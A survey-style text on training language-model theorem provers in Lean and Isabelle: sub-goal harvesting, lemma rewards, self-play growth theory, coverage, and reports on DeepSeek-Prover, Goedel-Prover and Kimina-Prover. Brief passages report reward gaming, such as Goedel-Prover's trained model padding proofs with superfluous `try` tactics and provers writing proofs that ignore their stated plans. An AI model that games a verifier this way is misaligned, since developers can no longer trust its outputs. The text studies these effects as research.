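Failed proofs are another source of sub-goals. Suppose a prover attempts the sixth-power theorem, proves `h3` and `h4`, and then makes a mistake in `h5`. Lean can report the goal at which the proof broke down:

```lean
x : ℝ
h : x ^ 2 = x + 1
h3 : x ^ 3 = 2 * x + 1
h4 : x ^ 4 = 3 * x + 2
⊢ x ^ 5 = 5 * x + 3
```

A program can make the last line the conclusion and the lines above it the premises. The result, `step5`, goes into the pool for later attempts.

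*LEGO-Prover* (2023) used an early form of harvesting in Isabelle. When the system failed to prove a lemma, it stored the statement in a list of requests, and a separate process later tried to prove the requests it had attempted least often. Proved lemmas went into a library that eventually held more than 20,000 entries, many of them variations on earlier ones. The language model, ChatGPT, received relevant lemmas in its prompt but had no further training. In a test of the library's effect, the system proved 50.4% of miniF2F problems with the growing library and 47.1% without it.

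A harvested goal may be false, because the failed attempt may have taken a wrong turn. Since repeated failures do not show whether a goal is false or just hard, developers can add the negation of each goal to the pool as well. A proof of either statement settles which of the two is true, so the developer can remove the other, and the proof itself becomes a training example. Consider this goal and its negation:

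```lean
theorem always_prime (n : ℕ) : Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41) := by
  sorry

theorem not_always_prime : ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41) := by
  intro h
  have h40 := h 40
  norm_num at h40
```

The formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, so testing small numbers would not reveal a problem. For n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41². A prover that finds this counterexample avoids all the attempts it would otherwise make to prove the first theorem.

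The negation has to include the premises too. For `step5`, the negation is that some real x satisfies all the premises but violates the conclusion. If the prover proves neither the goal nor its negation, the developer still does not know whether the goal is worth keeping.

### Learning to split from existing proofs

Most early work on sketches used Isabelle, whose Sledgehammer tool passes goals to conventional automated provers. The 2022 method *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* began with a natural-language proof written by a person or a language model. As Yang and colleagues describe it, a model turned that proof into a formal sketch with holes, which an automated prover then tried to fill.

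*SubgoalXL* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method solved 39.3% of miniF2F's test problems in Isabelle, compared with 20.9% for automation alone (Sledgehammer with 11 common tactics). Isabelle scores are not comparable with Lean scores because the two systems have different automation. The method used the pieces only to complete the proof at hand, and no model was trained on them.

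POETRY learned from human proofs how to split a theorem into sub-goals. Its developers cut each Isabelle proof into levels and replaced everything below the current level with the placeholder `sorry`. They attached the `sorry` to the step that states the claim, so that the model would learn to state a claim and postpone its proof in one step. At test time, the prover first searches for a complete sketch of the theorem's proof, then for proofs of the postponed claims, which may have sketches of their own. If it fails to prove a claim, it returns to the level above and looks for another sketch.

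The developers also trained a step-by-step prover on the same proofs without the `sorry` marks. POETRY's success rate was 3.9 percentage points higher on average, and it solved 42.2% of miniF2F's test problems with one search per problem. On theorems from Isabelle's libraries, the longest proof it found had 26 steps, compared with 10 for the step-by-step prover. The model, data and search settings were otherwise the same, so the gain can be attributed to the level-by-level method. POETRY did not train on any of its own proofs. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) later adapted the recursion to Lean, using `have` statements as the postponed claims.

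Zhao and colleagues added the self-training loop in SubgoalXL, which uses three models. One writes formal statements, one writes formal proofs, and one writes plans that list the steps of a proof in natural language. The team favoured formal proofs from which another model could reconstruct the plan, and retrained the three models for three rounds, starting each time from the original Llama-3-8B. The initial phase produced 27,000 verified proofs, and the three rounds added 3,156, 3,592 and 4,117.

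The success rate on miniF2F's test problems rose from 51.2% before the first round to 56.1% after the third. This increase does not measure the effect of training alone, because the final figure pools 16,384 attempts from 16 models, four from the initial phase and four from each round. More attempts by more varied models would probably have solved additional problems anyway.

A smaller experiment measured the effect of the sub-goal plans. With 64 attempts per problem, the full system solved 39.3% of the test problems and a version without the plans solved 36.5%, a difference of about seven problems out of 244. The gap was much wider on the validation problems, 46.3% against 34.8%. This may be partly because the worked examples that showed a model how to write the plans came from validation problems, so the test figures are the safer guide.

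### Rewarding lemmas when the theorem fails

In *Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically*, Dong, Mahankali and Ma (2024) used reinforcement learning to train one model both to propose lemmas and to prove them. While writing an Isabelle proof, the model can state a new lemma and use it immediately, but must then prove it in a separate attempt, possibly with further lemmas. The theorem counts as proved only if every proof in the resulting tree is correct, but a correct lemma earns its full reward even if the proof of the theorem fails.

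In one case, the model tried to prove that the shortest path from a point in a graph to itself has length 0. It proposed the lemma that no path between two points is shorter than the shortest path between them. Its proof of the theorem contained mistakes, but its proof of the lemma was correct and went into the training data.

The researchers started from a 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned it on human proofs from Isabelle's archive, and ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with 5,000 theorems each. For testing, they removed the lemmas that human authors had written for the purpose of proving each theorem. They also trained models that could not propose lemmas. The results with 16 attempts per theorem were:

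| Model | Archive test set | Files added after April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no new lemmas | 43.4% | 39.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, no new lemmas | 42.4% | 37.7% |
| Fine-tuned to propose lemmas | 40.8% | 36.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with lemmas | 45.5% | 39.5% |

Reinforcement learning raised the lemma-proposing model's score by 4.7 points on the first test set and 3.0 on the second, which contains newer files. Much of this gain recovered what the model had lost when it was fine-tuned to propose lemmas. The final model beat the best model that did not propose lemmas by 2.1 points on the first set and 0.1 on the second.

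Dong and colleagues found that the gain came mostly from theorems whose human proofs had at most two levels of lemmas. Of the lemmas the model proved in training, 37.7% were not in the original data, but they rarely involved complex ideas, and some only rephrased existing lemmas. The reward does not distinguish these from useful lemmas.

*Goedel-Code-Prover* solves the reward problem differently. Li, Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO to split theorems, using the score S as the reward. S can take any value from 0 to 1 and does not depend on proofs of the lemmas, so attempts in the same group can receive different rewards even when the prover cannot yet prove anything. For proving, they fine-tuned the same model on correct proofs, using a stronger model when it failed. They also added lemmas from successful splits to the problem set.

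The model verified 62.0% of 427 programs, 2.6 times as many as the strongest baseline. However, the baselines wrote or searched for proofs without the iterative splitting, and the comparison did not equalise compute. Li, Yang and colleagues call the contribution of reinforcement learning modest. It came after fine-tuning on 281,000 examples of splitting and 151,000 of proving, all generated with GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash.

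*Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4* reports that generating lemmas also helped reinforcement learning get past plateaus, because the lemmas widened the range of problems the model trained on.

### Sub-goals in search, and plans in hindsight

Sub-goals can also guide a search without any training. In *Bourbaki*, Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2025) combined two existing 7-billion-parameter provers with Monte Carlo tree search. At each step, the models can generate a tactic or a new claim. The search works on the most recent open claim first and, once that claim is proved, returns to the previous one. It scores a partial proof by its depth and the number of claims Lean has verified, so it gets some feedback long before the proof is complete.

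Bourbaki solved 26 of 658 PutnamBench problems with 512 samples. Using DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 7-billion-parameter model alone and 128 samples, the search solved 23 problems. Without the search, the model solved 15 with 128 samples and reached 23 only with 1,024. With another prover, STP, the search added just one problem at each of two budgets. The rating has a weakness, since a claim can be true and easy to prove but irrelevant to the theorem. Zimmer and colleagues note that their framework would also allow training with this kind of reward, but they tested only the search.

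A plan in natural language can serve some of the purposes of a sketch, and explaining a proof it has seen may be easier for a model than planning one from scratch. In *Learning to Plan by Looking Back*, Simon, Eble and Radons (2026) designed a training loop called hindsight hierarchies on this basis. A single model learns to reconstruct the plan behind a known proof, to predict that plan from the theorem alone, and to prove the theorem given the plan. Each plan has a detailed version and a one-sentence summary.

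The model writes several plans for the same proof. The prover attempts the theorem N times with each plan, without seeing the original proof. If M attempts succeed and their proofs average ℓ tactics in length, the plan scores M/N + η/ℓ, where η sets the weight given to short proofs. The system subtracts a penalty if the summary is too long relative to the detailed plan, and keeps the best plan for training if its score is high enough.

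The loop needs theorems that already have proofs. The Lean version uses 50,523 proofs from Mathlib, and a general-purpose model writes the first 15,000 plans. A composed proof could also serve as input, so the model could learn a plan for a theorem it had first solved in pieces. One weakness of the selection rule is that even a useless plan gets a high score if the prover can prove the theorem without help. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the model might learn to ignore its plans. They have implemented the method but have not yet published any experiments.

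## Theory: when the set of provable theorems can keep growing

A prover that trains on its own proofs keeps improving only while each round of training lets it prove new theorems. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) worked out conditions under which the prover never stops improving and the number of theorems it can prove grows exponentially. Their training loop includes a conjecturer, a model that invents new formal statements for the prover to practise on. Other theorists have studied what a model can learn when it rarely or never produces a correct answer.

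### Theorems as a graph

In Chen and Li's framework, every theorem is a node in a graph. A theorem counts as provable if the prover's success rate on it is at least p. An edge joins two theorems if every prover in a given class has success rates on the two that differ by at most p/2. With p = 50%, a prover that can prove a theorem will prove each of its neighbours at least a quarter of the time, so 16 attempts at a neighbour produce a proof with 99% probability.

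Their example of such a graph uses discrete logarithms. With small numbers, one such theorem is that some power of 2 leaves remainder 13 when divided by 23. Its proof is the exponent 7, since 2⁷ = 128 = 5 × 23 + 13. The next power, 2⁸, leaves remainder 3, so a prover that can find the exponent for 13 can find the one for 3 by going back one step to 13 and adding 1 to its exponent. If the provers in the class can use this shortcut, the two theorems are neighbours, and the 11 theorems of this kind form a ring.

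The loop starts from theorems with known proofs. In each round, the prover trains on a random sample of the current theorems. For each theorem outside the sample, the conjecturer picks a random neighbour, which the prover then tries to prove. The neighbours it proves become the theorems for the next round.

Chen and Li assume that, given enough samples, the new prover reaches the success rate p on all but a small share ε of the theorems it could have drawn, including those outside the sample. They do not assume any further generalisation, because the edges already guarantee a success rate of at least p/2 one step away from a provable theorem. There is no guarantee two steps away, so the prover has to retrain before the conjecturer moves again. They also assume that the conjecturer can list all the neighbours of any theorem.

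### The connectivity condition

How fast the loop finds new theorems depends on how many edges lead out of the set it already has. Write the degree of a theorem for its number of edges, and suppose the conjecturer picks every neighbour with equal probability. The connectivity condition then requires a constant κ such that every finite set A of theorems satisfies

κ · (number of edges leaving A) ≥ total degree of the theorems in A.

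The graph has to be infinite, because no edges leave the set of all theorems in a finite one.

The condition fails on an infinite line, where each theorem has two neighbours. A stretch of n theorems has total degree 2n, but only two edges leave it, one at each end. The constant would have to be at least n for every n, so no finite constant works.

On an infinite tree where each theorem has three neighbours, the condition holds. A connected set of n theorems has total degree 3n. It contains n − 1 internal edges, each of which accounts for two units of degree, so 3n − 2(n − 1) = n + 2 edges lead outside. Since 3(n + 2) is more than 3n, κ = 3 works. (A set in several pieces has even more edges leaving it.)

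| Theorems in the set | Edges leaving it on the line | κ needed on the line | Edges leaving it on the tree | κ needed on the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 100 | 102 | 2.94 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,002 | 2.99 |

Chen and Li proved that if the condition holds and ε is less than 1/(2κ²), the number of provable theorems grows exponentially with the number of rounds. When all theorems have the same degree, their lower bound after t rounds is

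(1 − ε)² · N₀ · [(1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²))]²ᵗ,

where N₀ is the number of starting theorems, if the loop draws them with equal probability. For the tree, ε has to be below 1/18, or about 5.6%. If the prover fails on 1% of the theorems in each round, the bound grows by about 10% per round and doubles in seven or eight.

### Why the growth is exponential

The proof uses a measure of how widely the loop's training is spread over the graph. Let D(x) be the probability that the loop draws theorem x for training. If N theorems share the probability equally, the sum of D(x)² over all theorems is 1/N. The reciprocal of that sum can therefore serve as an effective number of theorems even when the probabilities are unequal.

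Moving to random neighbours makes the sum smaller, because probability flows out of any region where it is concentrated. Using a known result about random walks, Chen and Li show that under the connectivity condition each move multiplies the sum by at most (1 − 1/(2κ²))². Discarding the theorems that the prover fails to prove has the opposite effect, because it raises the probabilities of the rest by a factor of up to 1/(1 − ε). When ε is small enough, the first effect is stronger, so the effective number grows by at least a constant factor in every round. The provable theorems carry at least 1 − ε of the total probability, so if no single theorem has much of it, there must be many provable theorems.

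With one starting theorem and no failures, the effective number after 100 rounds on the line is about 18, because a random walk keeps doubling back. On the tree, the bound guarantees that it is more than 90,000.

The result concerns only the number of provable theorems. Each new prover in Chen and Li's algorithm trains only on the latest theorems, so it may forget earlier ones. Polu and colleagues avoided this risk by keeping the successful proofs from all rounds in the training set.

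### Many theorems, few ideas

The set of provable theorems can grow exponentially while adding little of value. From any theorem T, a conjecturer can form "T and 1 + 1 = 2" and "T and 2 + 2 = 4", then extend each of these in the same two ways, and so on. The twentieth round alone adds more than a million theorems, but proving them takes no idea beyond the proof of T. Chen and Li give increasingly complex arithmetic problems as an example of such growth, and note that STP, a prover trained with a conjecturer, needed a filter to remove needlessly complicated statements.

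Chen and Li propose counting the theorems within a small number of steps, τ, of a provable one. They interpret these as theorems that a prover could reduce to a known one with a little reasoning at test time. Suppose two provers can each prove six theorems. If one prover's six all lie in the same tight cluster of the graph and the other's lie in two clusters, the second has more theorems one step away.

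The prover's training distribution gives a lower bound on this count. Chen and Li apply τ further random moves to the distribution and measure how widely it spreads. In a finite graph where all theorems have the same degree, their diversity measure is the effective number of theorems after these moves divided by the total number in the graph. Their improved conjecturer favours neighbours from which further moves lead to different theorems, to try to increase this measure.

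Suppose a graph has five clusters of 1,000 theorems, and each theorem has edges to the other 999 in its cluster and to one theorem in each of the other four clusters. A conjecturer that picks neighbours at random leaves its cluster in about 0.4% of moves, while the improved conjecturer, which looks one step ahead, leaves in about 80%. Chen and Li proved a speed-up for a special family of graphs that includes this one, but they report no experiments.

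However, the measure would not detect the padded versions of T. These form a tree, and Chen and Li point out that every finite set counts as diverse when the connectivity condition holds. The measure is useful for graphs with poorly connected clusters, and it depends on the edges reflecting real differences between proofs.

### Proofs that the model never samples

The growth theorem assumes that the prover already has a fair chance of proving each new theorem. A training loop cannot reinforce a proof that it never samples, and several theoretical results formalize this with a quantity called coverage. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage as the average, over all problems, of one divided by the probability that the model gives a best possible response. For a prover, this is the average number of attempts needed to find a correct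 proof, so lower values are better. Theorems A, B and C in the first section's table need 2, 20 and 1,000 expected attempts, an average of 341. Adding theorem D, which the model never proves, makes the average infinite.

According to *The Coverage Principle* (2025), good coverage is necessary and sufficient for this kind of training to succeed, and ordinary next-token training on text tends to produce it. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) looked for ways around poor coverage and found that deliberate exploration can reduce the number of responses that need checking. But they also proved that coverage sets a minimum number of samples for any algorithm that can access the model only by sampling from it.

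Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, calculated how many checks are needed to train a simplified language model. Each problem has one correct answer of N tokens, with k options for each token. If the model produces the answer with probability α, the number of checks is roughly proportional to 1/α, which can be as high as kᴺ if the model does no better than guessing. A checker that judges every token as the model writes it reduces this to about N · k, leaving other factors aside. For N = 5 and k = 4, kᴺ is 1,024 and N · k is 20, the same numbers as for the theorem with five sub-goals in the previous section. Lean's response to a single tactic is less informative than this checker's judgment of a token, because a legal step can still lead to a dead end.

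Training also takes less computation when it concentrates on the problems the current model gets wrong, according to the analysis in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Without this selection, the computation required is proportional to C/ε, where C is coverage and ε is the final error rate. With it, the computation is proportional to C + 1/ε, so the start-up term C remains. For C = 1,000 and an error rate of 1%, the two expressions equal 100,000 and 1,100.

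Experiments support this. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), reinforcement learning could improve models that had already learned to produce a target string some of the time, but it failed completely on models with no initial chance of producing it. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a puzzle in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. The expected number of groups of attempts in which switching succeeds, calculated before training, predicted which runs would learn to switch. Runs with about 35 such groups had even odds of learning it. When the original data showed the switch in 1 of 232 relevant decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1 in 232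 rate did.

The same experiment shows how a training loop can go beyond what the model samples at the start. The puzzle had nine rules, each with its own pair of tools. In one run, the model never tried the second tool for one of the rules, yet its probability of switching to that tool rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned to switch on the other rules and the habit generalised. If provers generalise in this way, training on one theorem can make a proof of a neighbouring theorem likely enough to be sampled. Chen and Li's growth theorem requires this to happen in every round.

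The distance between problems also matters. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a small transformer that learns to chain operations it can already perform. When the lengths of the chains in the training set increase gradually, progress on each length makes the next one learnable. Large jumps in length cause long plateaus. Polu and colleagues suspected similar gaps in difficulty among their competition problems. But a gradual increase is not enough for exponential growth, since the infinite line has no gaps and still offers only two new theorems at a time.

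Coverage can get worse during training. Huang, Jiang and colleagues constructed a case in which the average reward keeps rising while the best response becomes exponentially unlikely, because probability first moves to responses that are good but not the best. This cannot happen with a single theorem and a pass-or-fail reward, because the average reward is then the chance of a correct proof. But a prover trains on many theorems. If its success rate rises from 50% to 90% on theorem A but falls from 0.1% to 0.01% on theorem C, the average over the two rises from about 25% to 45%, but a proof of C now takes an average of 10,000 attempts instead of 1,000.

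In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) observed losses of this kind in reasoning models trained with verified rewards. With the same number of samples before and after training, more questions went from having at least one verified success to having none than the reverse. As a remedy, Huang, Jiang and colleagues propose penalising the model for departing from a recent copy of itself and replacing that copy regularly. They proved that this preserves coverage in simplified versions of GRPO and related methods.

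### Whether real mathematics fits the assumptions

Nobody can check the connectivity condition for real mathematics, because it concerns every finite set of theorems in an infinite graph whose edges depend on every prover in the class. A language model can memorise the proof of one theorem without learning to prove a similar one. If the class includes such a model, there is no edge between the two theorems. Excluding these models would give the graph more edges, but the class would still have to include a prover that can prove every theorem, because Chen and Li justify their assumption about training by supposing that it does.

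The theory also makes the very strong assumption that the number of training samples needed per round depends on the class of provers and the desired accuracy, but not on how many theorems the prover must cover. So a model of fixed size would have to generalise from the same amount of data to an exponentially growing set of theorems. This is plausible for padded versions of one theorem, but much less so for theorems that each need a new idea.

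Chen and Li acknowledge that their conjecturer does not adapt to the current prover. It also works from one theorem at a time, so it cannot combine "X implies Y" and "Y implies Z" into "X implies Z". Splitting a theorem into sub-goals does not fit the framework either, because a split connects one theorem to several others. But developers can test the central assumption on a small scale by measuring how often a prover succeeds on variations of theorems it has just learned, and whether that rate falls over many rounds.

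## Developers' reports: DeepSeek-Prover, Goedel-Prover and Kimina-Prover

In 2025, three teams released provers that anyone could download and reported how they had trained them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built DeepSeek-Prover. A group centred on Princeton University built Goedel-Prover. Numina, the organisation behind the NuminaMath problems, built Kimina-Prover with the Kimi team at Moonshot AI, another Chinese company. All three teams trained their models on proofs that Lean had accepted, but many of those proofs, and much of the accompanying reasoning, came from other models. The scores below date from 2025 or earlier, and newer systems have since surpassed them.

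### DeepSeek-Prover

The first DeepSeek-Prover (2024) learned by expert iteration on competition problems that a model had translated into Lean. Version 1.5, also from 2024, added reinforcement learning and could also use Monte Carlo tree search. *Goedel-Prover* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists miniF2F scores for both versions. With 32 attempts per problem, the first version scored 46.1%, and version 1.5 scored 48.2% before reinforcement learning and 50.0% after it. With 25,600 attempts, version 1.5 went from 55.8% to 58.5%, so the gain did not shrink with more attempts.

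Version 2 followed in April 2025. Its largest model has 671 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for version 1.5. According to *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, data collection began with proof sketches by DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model. Given a formal statement, V3 analysed the problem in natural language, divided the proof into steps, and wrote each step in Lean as a `have` claim ending in `sorry`. The researchers asked it only for sketches because general-purpose models of the time struggled to write finished proofs. A specialised 7-billion-parameter prover then tried to fill each gap, using the earlier claims as premises.

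Each claim also became two practice problems for expert iteration, one with the earlier claims as premises (like `step4` in the section on sub-goals) and one without them (like `step4_alone`). The practice pool also contained machine-translated problems and several open data sets, including the Goedel-Prover team's.

The sub-goals came from the validation half of miniF2F. During this curriculum, V3 and the small prover together solved 220 of the 244 validation problems, or 90.2%. The team was training on these problems, so this is not a test score. The finished 671-billion-parameter model solved only two of the remaining 24, with 8,192 attempts at each.

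The small prover could not solve some problems directly, although it had proved all of their sub-goals. For these problems, the researchers combined the sub-goal proofs into a complete Lean proof and attached it to V3's reasoning about how to split the theorem. They obtained only a few hundred such examples, which served as a cold start, a small data set that teaches a model the desired form of answer before reinforcement learning begins. In this case, the form was a plan in natural language followed by a Lean proof.

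The researchers then fine-tuned V3's base model, which had not been trained as an assistant, on these examples and on the proofs from expert iteration, which included no reasoning. The large prover was therefore built on V3's mathematical knowledge as well as its plans.

The researchers then trained the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning with GRPO, using problems that were difficult but solvable for it. At each step, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems and was rewarded for those that Lean accepted.

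They noticed that the model often wrote a proof that differed from its plan, so early in this stage they added a consistency reward, which penalised proofs that left out any lemma in the plan. Suppose the plan for the sixth-power theorem listed the claims `h3`, `h4` and `h5`, but the model proved the theorem in one line by guessing the right multiplier. Lean would accept the proof, but the consistency reward would penalise it. They reported that the reward improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need several steps, but gave no figures for its effect.

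Finally, they trained a new 7-billion-parameter model on the text that the large model had produced during reinforcement learning, a technique called distillation. They then put the small model through reinforcement learning of its own. Both sizes can write a proof with or without reasoning first, depending on the prompt. Their scores on miniF2F's test problems were:

| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 1 attempt | 32 attempts | 1,024 attempts | 8,192 attempts |
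|---|---|---|---|---|
| 671 billion parameters, with reasoning | 61.9% | 82.4% | 86.6% | 88.9% |
| 671 billion parameters, without | 59.5% | 73.8% | 76.7% | 78.3% |
| 7 billion parameters, with reasoning | 58.6% | 75.6% | 79.9% | 82.0% |
| 7 billion parameters, without | 55.5% | 68.0% | 73.2% | 75.0% |

For the large model, reasoning adds only 2.4 percentage points with one attempt but 10.6 points with 8,192. Distribution sharpening produces the opposite pattern. Reasoning also makes each attempt about nine times as long, but length does not explain the difference. The large model solves fewer problems in 1,024 attempts without reasoning than in 32 attempts with it, even though it writes more than three times as much text. However, the plans from V3 and the reinforcement learning were both for the reasoning mode, so the table cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of either.

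On PutnamBench, the large model solved 49 of 658 problems with 1,024 attempts when it reasoned first and 16 when it did not. The small model, when it did not reason first, solved 13 problems that the large one had missed. The section on audits examines the unusual proofs it used.

DeepSeek also tested the prover on 15 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school competition. A recent version of V3, working in natural language, found the correct answer to eight by majority vote over 16 responses. The prover was given formal statements that already contained the answers, and it proved six with 512 attempts. The two tasks differ because a correct answer doesn't need a rigorous argument, but the prover evidently could not yet prove in Lean every problem that V3 could answer.

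### Goedel-Prover's first version

The first Goedel-Prover, released in February 2025, is closer to plain expert iteration. Lin and colleagues trained two models to translate natural-language problems into Lean (a later section covers their errors) and used them on 928,000 problems. For most problems, they kept one translation from each model, which gave 1.64 million formal statements. They took another 140,000 from Lean Workbook, an existing collection of translated problems.

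In the first round, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 attempted every statement 16 times, and Lin and colleagues kept one correct proof, chosen at random, for each statement it proved. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's base model on these proofs to obtain the first Goedel prover. They then ran seven more rounds with the Goedel provers' own proofs, starting again from the base model each time. By the end, the provers had proved more than 800,000 of the 1.64 million statements.

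Checking proofs took a large part of the compute. A full-size round involved about 28 million proofs, which took six hours to write on 64 GPUs and ten hours to check on 8,000 CPUs. One pass of training took 12 hours on four GPUs.

With 32 attempts, Goedel-Prover's final model solved 57.6% of miniF2F's test problems, compared with 50.0% for the DeepSeek prover that supplied the first proofs. With 25,600 attempts, the scores were 64.7% and 58.5%. Both provers started from the same base model, so a stronger base cannot explain the difference. Most of the lead remains at 25,600 attempts, so sharpening alone doesn't seem to explain it either. But Goedel-Prover also had a very large new set of statements, and its first round, which used only DeepSeek's proofs, may account for part of the gain.

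The improvement did not extend to undergraduate mathematics. On ProofNet, the final model scored 15.2% with 32 attempts, slightly below the DeepSeek prover's 16.0%. Models that did better on miniF2F tended to do worse on ProofNet. Adding proofs from Mathlib to the sixth prover's training data raised its ProofNet score from 13.3% to 15.6% but lowered its miniF2F score from 56.6% to 54.1%. Lin and colleagues suggest that ProofNet and Mathlib mostly require handling mathematical concepts, while miniF2F's competition problems require longer reasoning about simpler objects.

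Goedel-Prover's developers also tried reinforcement learning on the finished model. GRPO raised its miniF2F score from 57.5% to 60.5% with 32 attempts, but only from 62.7% to 63.1% with 3,200. Most of the gain therefore disappeared with more attempts, unlike in DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. The trained model also used `try`, which runs a tactic and carries on whether or not the tactic works, an average of 5.2 times per proof, up from 1.5. With DPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse outputs, the average was 10.9 and the proofs became 63% longer. Lean accepts superfluous uses of `try`, so a reward that depends only on Lean doesn't discourage them.

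In one failed experiment with sketches, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote proofs, a program reduced them to sketches, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 tried to prove the sub-goals. This solved 76 of miniF2F's 244 validation problems, including only one that the prover had not solved alone. The prover alone solved 158. Two months later, DeepSeek reported solving 220 problems from a slightly revised set with its own combination of sketches and sub-goals. DeepSeek used a different model to write the sketches and kept training its prover on the sub-goals, but the reports do not show which of these changes led to the higher score.

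### Goedel-Prover-V2

The second version appeared in the summer of 2025 with models of 8 and 32 billion parameters. In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe a longer sequence of stages, which again began with DeepSeek's proofs:

1. Both sizes of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 attempted a large set of statements. Their correct proofs, with reasoning, became the first training set for Qwen3, a family of general-purpose models from Alibaba.
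2. The fine-tuned models and the larger DeepSeek prover produced examples of proof repair, which the team calls self-correction. Lin and colleagues trained the Qwen3 models again with these examples included.
3. The resulting provers worked on new problems close to their own level of difficulty, and their successes became a further training set.
4. Reinforcement learning followed.

The problems for the third stage came from a process that Lin and colleagues call scaffolded data synthesis, which has two branches. In one, when the prover failed to prove a theorem, the Lean tactic `extract_goal` turned the failed proof's open goals into separate statements, as in the harvesting described earlier. The team also added the negation of each statement.

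The other branch generated problems in natural language. The general-purpose model Qwen3-32B first tried to solve a problem in words. If the prover had failed on that problem, Qwen3-32B wrote simpler ones based on the main steps of its solution. If the prover had succeeded, Qwen3-32B wrote harder variants, for example by replacing a variable with a more complicated expression. A translation model then put each new problem into Lean, and general-purpose models judged the translation and filtered out problems that looked trivial or false. A problem counted as trivial only if all four judgments agreed that it was.

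In testing, the model could also revise a failed proof up to twice, each time using Lean's response to the previous version. With 32 attempts, this self-correction raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 88.1% to 90.4% on miniF2F and from 43 to 57 solved problems on PutnamBench.

An attempt with two revisions contains up to three proofs, so 32 attempts can contain 96. Without revisions, the model needed 128 attempts to reach 90.5% on miniF2F, so revising was not much more efficient than starting again when measured by the number of proofs. Revising did use less text, because an attempt with revisions was limited to 40,000 tokens in total, while a single proof could take 30,000. Lin and colleagues also tested up to five revisions with a much longer limit and reached 92.7% with 32 attempts. The score dropped significantly when they withheld Lean's error messages, so the extra tries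 alone don't explain the gain from revising.

In reinforcement learning, the model wrote proofs from scratch in half the tasks and corrected failed proofs in the other half. It made eight attempts at each task, and training used only the tasks on which one to six attempts succeeded. Lin and colleagues saw no significant difference between the several variants of GRPO they tried, but they report that the difficulty of the problems had a large effect on training.

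### Model averaging

Late in both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Lin and colleagues saw pass@1 rise while pass@32 fell, a sign that the model's proofs were becoming less varied. Their remedy was to average the trained model with the base model, parameter by parameter:

θ_avg = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ,

where θ₀ stands for the parameters of the base model, θ for those of the trained model, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If a parameter is 0.20 in the base model and 0.30 in the trained one, α = 0.8 makes it 0.28. The averaged model is no larger than either original and costs no more to run.

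Lin and colleagues tested values of α from 0.6 to 0.9 on models taken from three points in the reinforcement learning. As the base model's share increased, pass@1 always fell, while pass@32 rose and then fell. The benefit of averaging was greater when the model could correct its proofs. They averaged the model after its later rounds of fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning, each time accepting a lower pass@1 in return for more variety. A more varied model is also a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

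Averaging can recover variety that training has removed, but it does not give the model any new proofs to learn from. It also requires choosing k, the number of attempts per theorem, because a developer who needs a proof on the first attempt would want to give the base model less weight than one who can make 32 attempts.

### Kimina-Prover

DeepSeek's cold start went from a plan to a proof, while Kimina-Prover's went from a finished proof back to the reasoning behind it. For *Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025), the team collected complete formal proofs, some of them written by people, together with natural-language solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote reasoning that could have led to each proof. Examples are easy to obtain this way because a theorem does not have to split into pieces that a small prover can handle. However, reasoning written with the proof in view may leave out the false starts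 and decisions by which someone would have found it. Lean checks only the proof, not whether the reasoning is useful.

The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model, on this material and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. During that stage, pass@32 on miniF2F rose from 61.8% to nearly 69%. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the model solved 80.7% of the problems.

Numina later published a simplified version of the training program and described the rewards in *Kimina-Prover-RL* (2025). An answer gets no reward, even for a correct proof, unless it contains one block of reasoning and one block of Lean code. The full system also rejects repetitive reasoning and compares the tactics mentioned in the reasoning with those in the final proof. DeepSeek's consistency reward has a similar purpose but compares lemmas instead of tactics. Both teams had evidently found that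 a reward for correct proofs alone does not ensure that the proof follows the model's plan.

Even with such rewards, the prover could fail to turn its plan into a proof. The team released a stronger 72-billion-parameter model in July 2025, and Bailey (2025), a member of the team, opened the *Kimina Prover 72B Release Discussion Thread* on the Lean community's forum. One user there asked the prover to evaluate a standard integral. It worked out the right substitution in words, but got stuck in a loop while writing the Lean proof and repeated itself for about 60 pages. On a second try it got further but still didn't complete the proof.

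The thread also shows how quickly provers become outdated. In December 2025, Bailey wrote that the team did not plan to update its released models for Lean versions later than 4.15. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2 were tested on an even older version, 4.9.

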